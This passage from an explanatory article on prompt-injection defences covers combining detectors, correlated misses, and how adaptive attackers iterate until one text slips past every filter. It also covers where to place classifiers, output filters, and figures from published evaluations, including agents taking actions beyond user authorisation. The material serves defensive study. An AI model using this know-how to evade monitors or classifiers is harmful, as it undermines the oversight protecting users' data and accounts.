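| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

With Fable 5.1, the probes blocked 78% of the attempts that would have succeeded, but they protected only 13 of the 31 scenarios that the attacker could break without them. An attacker trained against the probes might do better.

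### What two detectors miss together

Adding a second detector helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose detector A misses 30% of attacks and detector B misses 20%, and the application flags a text if either one does. An attack then gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time if their errors are independent. But if A misses every attack that B misses, 20% of attacks still get through, the same as with B alone.

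In general, if the miss rates are $m_A$ and $m_B$, the share that both miss is

$$m_{AB} = m_A m_B + \rho\sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of zero gives 6% in this example, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 15%. The pair can also do better than 6% if each detector tends to catch what the other misses. That is the best argument for pairing a windowed perplexity filter, which catches gibberish, with a classifier, which catches override phrases. A plainly worded request, like the one in the newsletter, is likely to get past both.

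False alarms add up as well. If A flags 1% of clean texts and B flags 2%, the pair flags between 2% and 3%. The developer could instead flag a text only if both detectors do, which reduces false alarms and increases misses:

| Rule | Misses, if independent | Possible range | False alarms, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either detector does | 6% | 0–20% | 2.98% | 2–3% |
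| Flag only if both do | 44% | 30–50% | 0.02% | 0–1% |

A fair test of the first rule would compare the pair with a single detector at the same false positive rate. Lowering B's threshold until it flags 3% of clean texts would also catch more attacks, and might take less compute than running A.

The second rule resembles the system in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), though that system evaluates a coding agent's actions instead of incoming text. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reviews only those. On 10,000 real actions, the second check cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

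### Why an attacker makes the misses coincide

The 6% in the example applies to attacks written without regard to either detector. An attacker can write many versions of the newsletter and send only one that both detectors miss. The joint miss rate for the text people receive is then 100%, whatever the correlation was on the test set.

Independent errors make a text that gets past both detectors harder to find, but not by much. If each new version has a 20% chance of getting past B, an attacker needs 14 versions for a 95% chance that at least one passes. If each has a 6% chance of getting past both detectors, the attacker needs 49, which one person could still try in an afternoon. These numbers assume blind guessing. An attacker who gets feedback can keep the changes that help against one detector while working on the other, so both detectors don't have to fail by chance on the same version.

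Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working when they combined several filters, and conclude that stacking detectors does not solve the problem. Their results list each filter separately, so they don't show how much extra effort an attacker needs to beat a combination. They also tested single filters with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injections. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time without a filter, 95% with Prompt Guard 2 and 64% with PIGuard. The static attack succeeded 5% of the time without a filter, so a static test would have made the model look nearly safe.

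A second detector helps most when the changes that get an attack past the first make it more likely to be caught by the second. For example, a perplexity filter forces an attacker to write readable text instead of gibberish, and a classifier may be stronger on readable text. Against that attacker, the pair detects only what the classifier can detect in readable text.

### The argument for unrelated signals

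Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that most detectors look for the same few things and that developers should add different kinds of signals. One proposed detector looks for a change in writing style within a document, and another uses a method from genetics to match reworded versions of known attacks. An attacker would have to evade all of these detectors at once.

If the application flags a text whenever any detector does, adding another detector can only reduce the set of texts that pass. But there is little evidence so far about how large that reduction is. When Munirathinam adapted attacks to the matching detector, that detector's detection rate fell from 19 of 20 to zero. The style detector's rate fell from 20 of 20 to zero in the same kind of test.

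Munirathinam then ran the 20 texts that had evaded the style detector through the full system of 34 detectors, which caught all 20. One trained classifier flagged all 20 by itself, so combining it with the other detectors added nothing. With the classifier switched off, the rest caught 14. The texts were also adapted only to the style detector and still contained the open override attempts that other detectors are built to find. Munirathinam has planned a test that targets every layer but has not yet run it.

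A separate test used 50 business documents, 30 of them with injections written in the same tone as the surrounding text. Without the trained classifier, the system caught 22 of the 30 injections and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. The style detector alone caught none of the injections and flagged 2 clean documents, so it probably added only false alarms to the system in this test.

### Where to put a detector

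A detector can check text before it reaches the backend model, or check what the model is about to do. Claude Code's auto mode does both. A probe screens each file, web page or other tool result before it enters the agent's context. A second classifier judges risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not tool results or the agent's explanations.

This arrangement separates the two checks better than running two detectors on the same email would. The attacker's text never reaches the second classifier, so it can influence that classifier's decision only through the action the agent proposes. An attempt to send passwords to an unknown website will look suspicious whatever prompted it. Anthropic concludes that getting past both checks is significantly harder than getting past either one, but its published error rates for auto mode measure only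 the action classifier.

The second check also has limits. An attacker can aim for an action that looks like part of the user's task. In the newsletter example, there may be no action to judge, because the assistant only writes a summary that contains a link.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to refuse the task, but then a false alarm leaves the user with no summary. The assistant could instead skip the twelfth email, summarise the other eleven and tell the user what it omitted. This is less disruptive, although a clean email can still be left out.

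Another option is to remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest. This is less disruptive than blocking the whole text, but it depends just as much on finding the injection. *PIArena* tested one such tool, PISanitizer. It left the average score on clean text unchanged at 0.74 and reduced the success rate of the combined attack from 72% to 4%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 86% of the time.

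Auto mode's probe leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat it with suspicion, so a false alarm does little harm. But the agent may still follow the injection, as models in *BrowseSafe++* often did on pages they had flagged when asked. In November 2025 results from Anthropic's browser extension, the original safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. The rate fell to 1.4% after Anthropic improved both the classifiers and the response to an alarm, but the figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

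The application could also ask the user to approve actions, but people get used to approving them. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while the auto mode classifier caught 89%. Asking less often and more specifically may work better. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a ChatGPT safeguard that detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation.

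Auto mode combines these responses. If the action classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue, so most false alarms cause one retry. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user.

### Limits that don't depend on detection

A developer can also restrict what a deceived model can do. In one group of defences, the agent chooses its actions before it processes any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a new one. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their search tests because the attack was certain to fail in most of the test scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often must read a document before it can decide what to do next. They also wouldn't keep the attacker's link out of a summary, since writing the summary was already part of the plan.

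In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's hidden instructions. An automated attacker then tried to extract them, with ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. One defence was an output filter, written in ordinary program code, that blocked any answer containing text from the hidden instructions.

The output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, half of them against the filter alone and half against all the defences together. Every other defence tested separately eventually failed. Input screening, which combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier, was the first to suffer a near-total leak, in round 39. Deep and colleagues explain that an attacker can word a request in countless ways, whereas the filter only has to check for a short list of known strings. The filter acts on any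 match, however the request is worded.

The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because Deep and colleagues counted leaks much as the filter blocked them, by looking for exact text. If the model had paraphrased or encoded a secret, the answer could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. They acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing and that the paper recommends.

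The same study has some of the better evidence for combining defences. With the output filter removed, the other defences together leaked something in only 23 of 5,000 attacks. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so none contained a complete secret in plain text. Against each of those defences alone, the attacker had scored at least 0.9 within 300 rounds. The combination was much harder to break than its parts, at least for this attacker and this number of attempts.

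In the test, users attacked a chatbot directly, not through injected emails. The filter would not work unchanged on the newsletter, because the developer can't list the attacker's link in advance the way they can list a secret. The developer could instead remove every link from a summary, or every link to a site that the user hasn't approved. This rule would work even if the newsletter had completely deceived the model, but the user would lose some useful links.

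### Is a filter that works 99% of the time security?

In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) argues that catching 99% of attacks is not enough, because attackers will look for the remaining 1% until they find it. He contrasts this with attacks on databases, where the known fix works whenever developers apply it correctly. He says that if developers patch a language model's weakness with another language model, they can't know whether any gap remains. He allows that 95% may be good enough for some applications, such as those where a successful attack just produces a strange answer that only the attacker sees.

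Developers who use detectors mostly justify them as one layer among several. Nasr and colleagues beat every filter they tried, but still call detectors useful, if limited, because they are easy to add and they block unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic writes that its action classifier can be valuable without being flawless. Anthropic also scans all untrusted content in its browser extension, but says that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk.

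The two positions make different assumptions about the attacker. Suppose a thousand people each send one injection without adapting it to the filter. A filter that catches 99% lets only ten through. But if one person finds a text the filter misses and sends it to a thousand mailboxes, all thousand copies get through. Khodayari and colleagues found something closer to the first case on the open web, where nearly all confirmed injections came from a few dozen templates. The second case is the one that matters for an assistant with access to private data or money.

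OpenAI trusts screening less than Anthropic does. It says classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble con artists' tricks. Recognising such an attack can be as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore tries to limit the damage a successful attack can do. In December 2025, it had already said that prompt injection against AI browsers may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

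Some attacks succeed much less often against newer models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But in the coding test described above, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded against the same model in 11 of 40 scenarios, even with probes running.

Willison still held this view in August 2026. He described a case where auto mode's classifier let an agent start a malicious program, then blocked the agent's command to stop it after the agent had noticed the problem. This wasn't a typical prompt injection, because the agent had not followed instructions from a web page. Willison agreed with the researcher who reported the case that anyone whose agent might attract an attacker should run it in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach.
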